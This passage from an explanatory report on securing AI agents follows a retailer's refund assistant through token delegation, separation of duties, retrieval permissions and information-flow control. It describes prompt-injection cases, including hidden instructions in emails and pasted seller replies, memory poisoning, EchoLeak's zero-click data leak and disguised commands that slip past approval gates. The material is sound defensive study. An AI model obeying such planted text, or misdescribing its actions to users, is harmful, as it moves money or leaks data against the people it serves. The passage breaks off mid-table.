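When the flaw is a model's response to hostile text, the most dependable fix is often to change what the agent may do. Cline removed its bug-sorting agent and says that any future automation will be read-only, with no access to commands. Staff lose the agent's help, but attackers can no longer use it to run commands. A retailer could respond less drastically to a refund attack by lowering the automatic refund limit from $200 to $50 while its programmers add an ownership check. A larger number of honest customers would then have to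 wait for a clerk.

A filter is quicker to add and leaves the agent's abilities unchanged, but it blocks some legitimate requests and adds code that can have its own flaws. In March 2026, LiteLLM found that some custom guardrails, its term for such checks, could cause customers' access keys to appear in plain text in its logs, where anyone with access to the logs could read them.

Retraining can reduce a whole family of attacks, including wordings that nobody has reported. But it takes longer, and the developer can't identify which part of the weights caused the flaw. The new model may refuse more harmless requests or become easier to attack in some other way. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, was easier to attack than its predecessor on one benchmark. If the developer has released the weights for download, it can't make people delete the old ones.

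Suppliers may need more than one of these fixes. The retailer could lower the refund limit today, add a filter this week and test a retrained model next month. It shouldn't treat the flaw as closed after adding the filter just because the reported email no longer works.

### Reporting to more than one company

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw to the supplier privately and agrees on a publication date, so that users can get a fix before attackers learn about it. An ordinary product usually has one obvious supplier, but a prompt injection at the retailer could involve the company that made the model, the gateway's developers, the maker of an add-on and the retailer itself.

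An attack on one company's model may also work on its rivals' models. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on rival models. Reporting these attacks only to Anthropic would have left the other companies' users exposed, and publishing the wording would have given it to attackers. It would make sense for a coordinator to pass such reports to every affected developer, as coordinators already do for flaws in shared software.

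The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* addresses the related problem of AI companies finding flaws in other people's software. For six months, selected companies may assign CVE identifiers themselves if people have validated the findings and the evidence is reproducible. They must notify the supplier before publishing and propose a fix where feasible. If the supplier can't assign identifiers itself, the AI company may publish a record after 72 hours, provided nobody else has. That leaves a volunteer very little time to write and test a fix, although the pilot also asks companies to avoid exposing unfixed flaws where they can.

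### More flaws than people can fix

The CVE list had 48,171 new entries in 2025, an average of 132 a day. In spring 2026 the analyst Jerry Gamblin counted 174 a day and forecast 70,135 for the whole year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Ken Williams of Broadcom said that AI tools were producing substantially more findings. Gamblin argued against treating the growth as a catastrophe, since only a small fraction of flaws need urgent action. Another speaker, Robert Hansen, added that published flaws were increasing much faster than the flaws attackers use. These are fair warnings against panic, but someone still has to examine each new flaw to find out whether it needs urgent action.

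Finding a flaw now takes much less work than dealing with one. Forum participants described duplicate reports, false alarms and long AI-written submissions that volunteers had to read before they could tell whether the problem was real. They wanted reports to include a short demonstration, a test and a proposed patch. AI can also help with repairs. Chris Nims of Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes discussed needed no human changes, though people still reviewed them. Unlike a bank, the volunteers who maintain a small package often can't afford reviewers.

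Publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them what was wrong. In *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) warn that attackers using AI agents may be able to exploit a flaw as soon as the patch appears, before users have upgraded. LiteLLM therefore gives some customers the most serious fixes privately before publishing them. Everyone else stays vulnerable a little longer, but attackers also have to wait to see the patch.

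This adds a risk to the three-day cooldown. The wait protects the retailer from a malicious release like the one in March, but during those three days an attacker could study a genuine fix and use the flaw against anyone who hasn't installed it. PyPI recommends pairing cooldowns with a scanner that looks for known flaws, and two popular update tools skip the wait for security fixes by default. The retailer could do the same, and test each urgent update on a server that has no customer data or working credentials.

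## Whose authority does an AI agent act with?

In both LiteLLM attacks, the attackers used somebody else's token, and the systems that checked it accepted it. The refund assistant also carries credentials, so the retailer has to decide whose rights those credentials give it.

Identity specialists divide this into three questions. Authentication establishes who is making a request, authorisation determines what they may do, and delegation records whom they are acting for. Suppose the customer who bought the kettle is customer 881. Before paying the $62, the refund service should confirm that the request comes from the assistant, that the assistant may handle refunds of this size, and that it is acting for customer 881, who owns order 4417.

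Which software is making a request, what authority it has and who granted that authority are separate questions. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports on a meeting of the IETF, which writes technical standards for the internet. Flanagan points out that a service that knows which software is making a request still knows very little about whether to allow it. A service can also check an agent's authority without learning who granted it, much as a cinema accepts a ticket without asking who paid.

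People also mean different things by an agent's identity. Flanagan notes that standards writers have often failed to distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. If the retailer runs 20 copies of its assistant and one starts behaving oddly, staff need to be able to cut off that copy without stopping the other 19.

### Three ways to give the assistant access

The quickest method is a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The retailer probably already has one that its stock and accounting programs share. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a company that connects a purchasing assistant to such an account to meet a deadline. Two weeks later, auditors find that the assistant has placed orders without competition and changed suppliers' bank details. The investigators have chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs,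 but no clear explanation of what happened.

At the retailer, a shared account would let the assistant refund anyone's order, making it a confused deputy. The log would show the same account name no matter which program made the refund. The trade publication Enterprise Security Tech describes the same problem in compromised agents with excessive permissions, which can approve payments while looking legitimate in audit logs.

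Alternatively, the assistant could work inside the customer's own signed-in session, as a browser agent does. It then couldn't touch order 1182, because customer 881 can't. But it could do anything customer 881 can, such as changing the delivery address or closing the account, and the log would show that the customer had done it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people routinely share their own credentials with agents. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something if they later deny it. If customer 881 disputed a $300 order, the retailer couldn't tell whether the customer or the agent had placed it.

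With delegated authority, the assistant has an identity of its own and receives limited permission to act for one customer.

| Arrangement | What the assistant can reach | Who appears in the log | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Every customer's orders | The shared account | Change the key, which also stops the other programs |
| Customer's session | Everything in that customer's account | The customer | End the session |
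| Delegated authority | What the customer's claim requires | Both the customer and the assistant | Withdraw that one permission |

### A token exchange, step by step

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program use somebody's account by presenting a token, without learning their password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade existing tokens for a new one. The retailer could use this for refunds.

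The kettle email alone can't start the process, because a sender's address is weak proof of identity. The assistant therefore replies with a link to the retailer's website.

1. The customer signs in, picks order 4417 from a list and agrees that the assistant may handle the claim. The retailer's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, creates one that identifies customer 881.
2. The assistant proves its own identity with a secret key and receives a token that identifies the assistant.
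3. The assistant sends both tokens to the authorisation server and requests a third, for a refund on order 4417.
4. The server checks both tokens and the customer's agreement. It then issues a signed token that expires after five minutes.
5. The assistant sends this token to the refund service with its request.

The contents of the third token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "customer-881",
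  "act": { "sub": "refund-assistant" },
  "aud": "refund-service",
  "exp": 1796465100,
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "refund_claim", "order": "4417", "max_amount": 62 }
  ]
}
```

Here "sub" (subject) is the customer the assistant acts for, and "act" (actor) is the assistant. Only the service listed under "aud" (audience) should accept the token. The token expires at 10:05 UTC on 5 December 2026, written as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. The last field limits the token to one claim and comes from an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which NIST describes as a response to the broad permissions in older tokens.

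The refund service checks the signature, the audience and the expiry time. It then checks that customer 881 owns the order and that the assistant is allowed to handle the claim.

The same standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token has no "act" field. In Token Protocol Explorer's *Token exchange impersonation*, a user named Charlie receives a token that nobody can distinguish from one that another user, Bob, obtained himself. A developer who chose this option would lose the record of the assistant's part in the refund, so using OAuth doesn't guarantee that a company can trace what its agents did.

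### What the assistant may do

The target rule is that an action needs permission from three directions:

allowed actions = U ∩ A ∩ T

U is the set of actions the user may take, A is the set the agent may take, and T is the set that belongs to the current task. ∩ means an action must be in all three. Suppose customers may claim refunds on their own orders, and the assistant may submit claims of up to $200 for immediate payment.

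| Request | Open to customer 881? | Open to the assistant? | Part of this task? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $62 on order 4417 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Refund $62 on order 1182, a stranger's | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Change customer 881's address | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Refund $45 on order 4390, also customer 881's | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

The task is the hardest of the three to define. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions aren't fully predictable. A refund claim is predictable enough, but the customer should still choose the order on the website. If the model filled in the order number after reading the email, text hidden in it could change the task too.

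### Chains of agents

Suppose the refund assistant asks a warehouse agent whether the kettle has come back, and the warehouse agent asks the courier's agent for the delivery photograph. Each agent needs authority to do its part, and each might exchange the token it received for a new one.

The new token can list the earlier agents inside the "act" field. But under Jones and colleagues' standard, a service must base its decision only on the user and the latest agent, and treat the earlier agents as information. The courier's service would therefore ignore the refund assistant's limits when deciding what the warehouse agent may see. To preserve the target rule, the authorisation server has to remove permissions at each exchange and never add any. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, an emerging specification meant to help with this.

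Companies also need a common way to record the chain. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft from April, argues that existing standards supply useful parts but no consistent way to show who acts for whom across different kinds of token. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, write that agents pass on instructions and credentials through relationships that they rarely verify cryptographically. Every handover could then leave nobody clearly accountable. Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests of CaMeL illustrate the danger, since the attacks that still worked were those that passed from one agent to another.

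A complete record reduces privacy. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that sees only the booking learns much less than one that receives the whole instruction. If several companies use the same identifier for this person, they can combine what they know. The courier needs proof that the request for the kettle's delivery photograph came from somebody entitled to it, but it doesn't need customer 881's account number or the reason for the claim.

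### Withdrawing permission

If a customer withdraws permission at 10:01, the token may still work until it expires at 10:05. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, which they can do without contacting the authorisation server. The retailer could have the refund service check every token with the server, but refunds would then stop whenever the server was down.

Chains of token exchanges make the delay longer. If each agent exchanges its token just before it expires, and each new token lasts five minutes, three tokens in a row can work for almost 15 minutes after the customer has withdrawn permission. The server can prevent this by giving no token a later expiry time than the one it replaces. But an agent with several hours of work then needs some other way to renew its authority while the customer is asleep.

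Companies also forget about old agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that machine identities in companies, including agents, service accounts and tokens, outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. When an employee leaves, the company normally closes that person's account, but an agent they set up may keep running on its own credentials. If every agent has a named owner, the company at least knows which ones to review.

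### A stolen token

In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens from Drift, Salesloft's sales chat assistant. Drift's customers had connected it to their Salesforce databases, so the tokens gave access to those databases. The attackers spent about ten days exporting data and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Google's threat analysts put the number of potential victims at more than 700 organisations. Because the tokens were valid, the attackers didn't need to fool a model or find a flaw in Salesforce's software.

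Tokens of this kind are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. NIST recommends binding tokens to their owners with methods such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession. A program using the token then has to use a private key with every request, so a copied token is useless without the key. This stops a thief who finds a token in a log or configuration file, where NIST says tokens are often left unprotected, but not one who has taken over the server that holds both the token and the key.

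A five-minute lifetime also limits the damage, provided the thief can't get a new token. Programs like Drift work unattended, so they usually hold a second, longer-lived credential for renewing their tokens, and a thief would target that instead.

These are old weaknesses. Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems* describes a draft NIST report on how organisations fail to protect, validate and revoke tokens. NIST (2026) published the final guidelines on 15 September.

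### Where the standards stand

Booth and colleagues' concept paper, published in February 2026, proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. It is mostly questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action and how to tie that action to a human's approval. The project would cover agents that a company runs itself and exclude those from untrusted outsiders, so it would help with the retailer's own assistant but not with a shopping agent that a customer sends to the website.

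NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). After the concept paper, it published the August blog post and, in October, a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), has a summary of the comments and a resource hub. NIST has not yet published the project description, and the practical guide it promised in the concept paper would come after that.

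The non-profit OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth and lets a service confirm who has signed in. Members of its group on identity management for AI study threats to agents and wrote the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). The foundation's AuthZEN standard gives programs a common way to request a decision from a separate policy service on whether to allow an action. The refund service could use it to query the retailer's reference monitor.

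According to Booth and colleagues, the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, mainly uses OAuth for authorisation and follows the draft of OAuth 2.1. A tool server can therefore refuse an agent that lacks the right token. But the token doesn't show whether the model made the request in response to the customer's words or to something hidden on a product page.

The question of authority is least settled for agents that consumers bring themselves. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* lists distinguishing between humans, authorised agents and malicious bots as a critical challenge. The FIDO Alliance, which develops sign-in standards, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage. NIST also expects people to keep sharing their passwords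 with agents unless the secure method is as easy.

### Reading an email with the sender's rights

The privilege-drop rule in David C's article for the NCSC limits a model to the rights of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The retailer can use delegated tokens to apply this rule.

Suppose customer 881 signs in and writes, "My kettle from order 4417 arrived cracked, please refund it. I've pasted the seller's reply below." The seller, an outside company, has hidden an instruction in its reply for the assistant to close every complaint about the seller's products.

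Before the assistant opens the message, its context contains only the retailer's instructions, and it may look up any order. When the message arrives, the software exchanges the assistant's broad credential for a token limited to customer 881. The model can now see customer 881's orders and file a claim, as the customer could on the website. Customers can't issue their own refunds, so the refund service, which is ordinary code acting for the retailer, checks the claim and makes the payment. The instruction to close complaints fails because customer 881 has no right to close other people's.

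The software has to make this change, since a model that has followed the seller's instruction can't be relied on to give up its own rights. The software also must not restore those rights while the message is still in the context, so the assistant needs a fresh context before it does anything for the next customer.

Because customer 881's message includes the seller's reply, a strict reading of the rule leaves the model only the rights that both people have. The seller can't claim refunds for customer 881, so the honest claim would fail too. The model could avoid this by filing the claim before it reads the seller's words, but the software may not be able to tell where the pasted reply begins. If the software treats the whole message as customer 881's, the seller's instruction gets customer 881's rights. The instruction could then cause the model to withdraw that customer's claim, but not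 anyone else's.

Outside sellers' product pages cause the same problem, because the assistant retrieves them for nearly every complaint. The retailer could have its staff check the pages, or give the model only fields that are hard to put instructions in, such as price and size. The rule works best when each piece of text has one known author. An assistant that mixes many sources would soon lose almost all its rights.

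### Separating the proposer from the approver

Accountants have long required that the person who requests a payment can't also approve it. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built and tested a version of this rule for agents that run commands on a computer. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor carries out what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the records. Jing assumes the agent is hostile, whether on its own or because of a prompt injection.

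Agents can submit an action as a form with fixed fields, such as "delete" and the full location of a file, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a command. Each approval works once and covers the exact contents of the file that will run. At the retailer, approval to refund $62 on order 4417 then couldn't be used for a second or larger payment.

The 313 test cases included 54 ordinary tasks and 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden action. Five of the disguised commands could never have run, which left 117.

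| Protection | Disguised attacks that worked | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last step made a large difference, so much of the improvement came from the operating system's sandbox. The sandbox also caused all six refusals among the 54 ordinary tasks, though with so few tasks the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. The gate allowed the agent to use a temporary folder where the sandbox didn't permit changes. Matching the two sets of rules might avoid some of the refusals.

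Checking the exact contents of files raised the share of tampering and credential attacks that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%, but it did nothing against disguised commands. An early version of the gate checked only the description of an action, so an attacker could get a harmless file approved and then replace it. In two of seven tests of this attack, the system actually deleted a decoy file. Another version let attackers reuse old approvals. Jing found these faults by running attacks, after design reviews had missed them.

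The log also lost 31% of entries when eight programs wrote to it at the same time. Jing fixed this by having the programs take turns, but writes then took about 4.5 times as long. A company that relies on its log to establish who authorised a refund should test it under a realistic load.

Jing also gave three models a plain instruction to seek approval before any dangerous action, and reports that between 89.8% and 100% of disguised attacks succeeded. Those figures make the models look worse than they were, because Jing counted a request for approval as if the agent had approved it itself, even though the instruction required the agent to ask. That assumption is sensible for an agent running unattended, but an attentive person would have stopped some of those attacks. Jing applied the same assumption to the full design, so the comparison between the plain instruction and the full design is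 fairer than the individual figures.

One person designed both the system and the attacks and ran them on a single Windows computer, so results may be quite different on other systems. Jing also didn't test agents that work together to get around the rules. If the retailer used one model to propose refunds and a second copy to approve them, the same hidden text might work on both. A clerk or a monitor made of ordinary code would be more independent.

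### A valid token doesn't prove that the user wanted the action

Suppose customer 881 asks how much a refund on the cracked kettle would be but would prefer a replacement. The assistant misunderstands and claims the refund. Every check succeeds because the customer has signed in, the assistant has proved its identity, and the token covers order 4417, but the customer still gets the wrong result. A hidden instruction could also cause the assistant to make the same request.

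A token records what an agent is permitted to do, which is usually broader than what the user wants at a given moment. Narrowing the task reduces this gap, and some payment systems use mandates, which are signed records of what a buyer has agreed to. But if an agent has any freedom to choose, it will be permitted to make some choices the user would have rejected.

The obvious remedy is to ask the user first. A message such as "Refund $62 for order 4417 to your card, instead of sending a replacement?" would let them catch the misunderstanding. Ordinary code needs to display the actual request, because a model that has followed a hidden instruction might describe the action misleadingly. The approval should cover only that action, as in Jing's design, unlike the bug-report tag in Eykholt and colleagues' penetration test.

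An agent that keeps asking for permission could teach its user to approve requests by reflex. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to attacks in which a thief who has somebody's password sends sign-in requests to their phone until they press "approve". It argues that reflexive approval defeats the purpose of asking, because the click doesn't show that anybody made a decision. NIST offers no measurements for agents, so it is unclear how many requests people tolerate before they stop reading them.

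In the earlier retailer example, a clerk who reviewed all 10,000 monthly refunds would see 199 honest claims for every dishonest one. At 30 seconds each, the work would take 83 hours, and the clerk's attention might fade. If a tenth of the claims are for more than $100, reviewing only those would take about eight hours and leave time to look at each one properly.

Asking the user can also give attackers a new opening. The Model Context Protocol has an elicitation feature that lets an agent request more information from the user mid-task. NIST warns that agents could use it to request passwords, and the protocol's guidance is not to use it for sensitive information. Some AI companies are instead experimenting with having the user approve a plan for the whole task at the start. This reduces interruptions, but the user has to judge steps before their details are known.

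The retailer also has to choose the right person to ask. Customer 881 can confirm that they want a refund, but a dishonest customer would do the same. The retailer should decide whether to pay by applying its own rules or asking its clerk. The clerk should see the original email and the order record alongside the assistant's summary, because text that misled the assistant may also have distorted the summary.

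## How can access rules follow data through an AI system?

Customer 881's token controls which order record the assistant may open, but not what the assistant does with the contents. Suppose the record includes a clerk's note that customer 881 has reported three broken kettles this year and may be lying. The assistant needs the note to decide whether to pass the claim to a person, but it shouldn't repeat the note in its reply. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) treat reading data and sharing it as separate decisions, so an agent that may read a document needs further permission to send it to an outside service, another agent or a customer.

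### Sensitivity labels and leak scanners

Data governance teams begin by classifying data according to how much harm its disclosure would do. The retailer might class its product pages as public, its staff rotas as internal, and its customer records and supplier contracts as confidential. A machine-readable sensitivity label stores the class with the file, so a mail program can block confidential files from being sent outside the company.

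Data loss prevention (DLP) software scans outgoing data for sensitive information by checking labels or searching for patterns. To find card numbers, for example, a scanner looks for 16 digits in a row. Working from right to left, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total for a genuine card number is a multiple of 10. Only one random number in ten passes this test, so the scanner raises fewer false alarms about order numbers and phone numbers.

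Microsoft has extended these controls to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's emails, files and chats to answer questions. In November 2024 Microsoft gave administrators a way to stop Copilot from processing files and emails with a chosen label. Microsoft says Copilot also labels its own answers.

### How retrieval loses the rules

The labels can get lost when an assistant's software builds a search index of the documents. The software has to read every document to build the index, so it often runs under an account with very broad rights. If the search then selects text only by how well it matches the question, a customer who asks about kettle prices could get part of a supplier's contract.

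The software also cuts documents into pieces of perhaps a few hundred words, because a short passage is easier to match to a question than a whole document. The label and the list of permitted readers are attached to the file. Unless the software copies them to every piece, a page from a confidential contract will have nothing to mark it as confidential or limit who can read it.

The model then rewrites what it receives. Suppose the retailer pays its supplier $24.80 for the $62 kettle, and its scanner blocks any message containing "wholesale price" or a figure from the contract. If the model answers that the retailer pays two-fifths of the shop price, it reveals the same secret without matching either pattern.

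The most reliable remedy is to check permission before retrieval. The software stores each piece with its label and permitted readers, and searches only the pieces that the user is allowed to read. A model can't reveal a contract it has never received, however an attacker words the request. The software should apply this check before it ranks the results. If it picks the ten best matches and then discards eight that the user isn't allowed to read, the model receives only two.

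Permission checks can go wrong if the index uses old copies of the permissions. If the index updates them only at night, an employee who loses access to a file at 9 a.m. can still reach it through the assistant for the rest of the day. The software could look up the current permissions for the few pieces of text it is about to use, but each answer would take a little longer.

Removing secrets from the finished answer is harder, because a filter has to recognise them in any wording, language or code. The filter also acts too late if the agent has already put the secret in a tool call. But it can catch data that a permission check would let through, such as a card number that a customer typed into an email. It makes sense for the retailer to use both the permission check and the filter, but not to give supplier contracts to the model and rely on the filter to catch every leak.

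### Forgotten permissions

A permission check doesn't help if the permissions are wrong. Suppose a manager shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company so that one colleague could open it, and never changed the setting back. Nobody came across it for three years. An assistant that searches everything its user is allowed to open can find it in seconds when somebody asks what the warehouse manager earns.

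This is called oversharing. Microsoft says that Copilot follows a company's existing access policies, and in this case those policies would cause the leak. Before switching on such an assistant, the retailer could search for confidential files that everyone can open and ask their owners whether everyone still needs access. It could also make new sharing links expire after a month.

### What an assistant remembers

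Some assistants have a memory, where the software saves notes from earlier conversations to add to later contexts. Suppose the retailer's buyers and customers use the same assistant, and it saves the $24.80 price while helping a buyer. If all users share one memory, a customer could later receive that price. Giving each user a separate memory prevents this, but a buyer who moves to another department could still receive supplier prices they should no longer see. Zhou and Zhang warn that a saved result can outlast a user's access to its source.

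Memory can also carry an attack from one conversation to the next, as in the attack on ChatGPT's memory that leaked users' later conversations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the memory should have been a trusted record of the user's preferences that text from a website or document could not change. In a hypothetical case from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. Weeks later, the assistant strongly recommends a particular cloud supplier, and the company commits millions to a contract.

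If each note kept the label and source of the text it came from, the software could check permission again before using the note. Staff could also find and delete every note that came from a malicious page.

### Two faults in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot that they named EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email that caused Copilot to leak internal data when the employee later asked it a question, even if the employee never clicked anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and that the details became public on 11 June. *CVE-2025-32711* (INCIBE, 2025), a record published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

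Checking the employee's permissions would not have stopped the leak, because the employee was entitled to read both the email and the internal files. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the failure an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source made the model use trusted data without the user's consent. This violated least privilege, since an email from outside the company should have no power over data inside it. Reddy and Gujral recommend basing access control on provenance, meaning where each piece of text came from.

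Aim's two accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia knew of no setting that could have prevented the attack. In its Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, Aim Security blames Copilot's default configuration and says companies can use DLP tags or make Copilot ignore outside emails. The accounts may differ because the second option came later. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches introduced ways to restrict the use of outside messages. In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) listed data governance, user consent and fixed blocks on known leak routes among its ways of limiting the damage from an injection.

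In the second fault, which involved no attacker, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential in early 2026, even though companies had DLP policies to prevent this. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) dates the discovery to 21 January. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*, which quotes Microsoft's advisory, attributes the fault to a code error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected and that Microsoft has deployed a fix. But replies in Sent Items often include the original email, so Copilot could presumably read some incoming mail too.

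The emails had the right labels and the administrators had set the right rule, but Copilot didn't apply it in two folders, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. This was a failure of complete mediation. People can normally read their own drafts, so the fault didn't necessarily show anyone a message they couldn't already open. But some companies don't want an AI system to process confidential emails at all. They could test for this kind of fault by putting a labelled email with an invented fact in every folder and asking the assistant about it after each update.

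### Information flow control

Information flow control gives a label to every item an agent reads and passes the labels on to whatever the agent produces. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use a secrecy label, which lists the people who may read an item, and a trust label, which records whether an attacker could have tampered with it. The refund assistant's data might have these labels:

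| Item | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Record of order 4417 | Customer 881, staff | Trusted |
| Clerk's note about false claims | Staff | Trusted |
| Customer 881's email | Customer 881, staff | Untrusted |
| Seller's product page | Everyone | Untrusted |

When the model produces a text z from items x and y, the software combines their labels:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

trust(z) = trusted if x and y are both trusted, otherwise untrusted

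So only people who may read both sources may read the result, and one untrusted source makes the result untrusted.

Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. The retailer's policy could let the assistant pay a refund only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted, and send a message only to people allowed to read everything the message is based on.

Suppose the assistant drafts a reply from the order record and the clerk's note. Customer 881 and staff may read the order record, but only staff may read the note, so only staff may read the reply and the software doesn't send it to customer 881. If the assistant uses the order record and the product page instead, customer 881 may read the reply. But the product page is untrusted, so the assistant can't pay a refund from the same context, which prevents an instruction hidden on the page from moving money.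 The page could still make the assistant tell customer 881 something false. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the secrecy rule alone limits where information can go but doesn't stop prompt injection.

These rules also catch honest mistakes. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains unpublished sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to know them. After the agent reads both emails, its reply can be read only by {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't write to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could have replied to him without asking.

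The same rules could have stopped EchoLeak if the software had treated links and images in answers as ways to send data out. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels. Costa and colleagues' basic design checks only tool calls and assumes that answers to the user are harmless. They mention that developers can also check answers, which would be wise because EchoLeak sent data out through an answer.

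### Why labels spread

These rules would soon prevent the refund assistant from doing its job. It has to read customer 881's email to handle the claim, but the email makes the context untrusted, so the software blocks the refund. If the assistant then reads an email from customer 902 in the same context, the permitted readers are {customer 881, staff} ∩ {customer 902, staff} = {staff}, and it can't reply to either customer.

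*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. It happens because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a model's output, so the software has to assume that all of them did. Some researchers are trying to measure an input's influence by removing it and seeing how much the model's actions change. For now, the retailer could start a fresh context for each email. This would keep customer 881's data separate from customer 902's, but the assistant would still have to read an untrusted email before paying a refund.

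The retailer therefore needs exceptions. Declassification releases specified secret information to more people. For example, the retailer could let the assistant tell customer 881 that a clerk will review the claim, even though this decision is based on the clerk's private note. Endorsement lets the software treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. For example, the retailer could endorse the order number in an email after ordinary code confirms that the sender owns the order.

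A careless exception can undo the protection. If the retailer endorsed everything a signed-in customer sent, it would also endorse any hidden instruction in a seller's reply that the customer had pasted.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, an agent that puts these ideas into practice. It stores untrusted text in variables that the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents. As in CaMeL, a second model without tools can answer questions about the hidden text. The planning model can also open a variable and read it, but the context then becomes untrusted, which restricts what the agent can do next.

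FIDES can also limit the form of the second model's answers. If the question is whether the kettle is damaged, FIDES can restrict the answer to yes or no, which leaves no room for an instruction. The policy may therefore accept the answer even though it comes from an untrusted email. But a false "yes" is still enough to claim $62. If the answer is a four-digit order number, there are 10,000 possible values, and an attacker could use one to point to a stranger's order. The retailer would still need to check who owns the order. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because few of the tasks needed it.

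Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policy checks, none succeeded against either. That result depends on accurate labels. The researchers labelled as untrusted every type of field in which AgentDojo plants an attack, whereas a company has to work out for itself where attacks might appear.

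The checks greatly reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With checks, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings. The ordinary agent averaged 42% with checks and 84% without them. The ordinary agent did better than FIDES on travel, where the policy allowed many tools to run in an untrusted context and GPT-4o had trouble using variables correctly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Some banking tasks failed as intended because they required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in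 it.

### Asking for approval less often

When an action breaks the policy, the software can ask a person to approve it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, an agent built on top of FIDES to reduce the number of these requests. Prudentia's planning model receives the labels and the policy, so it can choose steps that don't need approval. Before opening a variable, it must also explain why it needs to.

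Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a piece of data once, rather than approve each action that depends on it. For example, if an email lists ten jobs that would each normally need approval, the user can endorse the email and the agent can do all ten without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out a similar option for declassification, because whether private information should be shared depends on the situation. Users therefore approve each release separately.

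The table shows AgentDojo results with the model o3-mini. The first column of figures counts approvals across all the tasks that each agent completed.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
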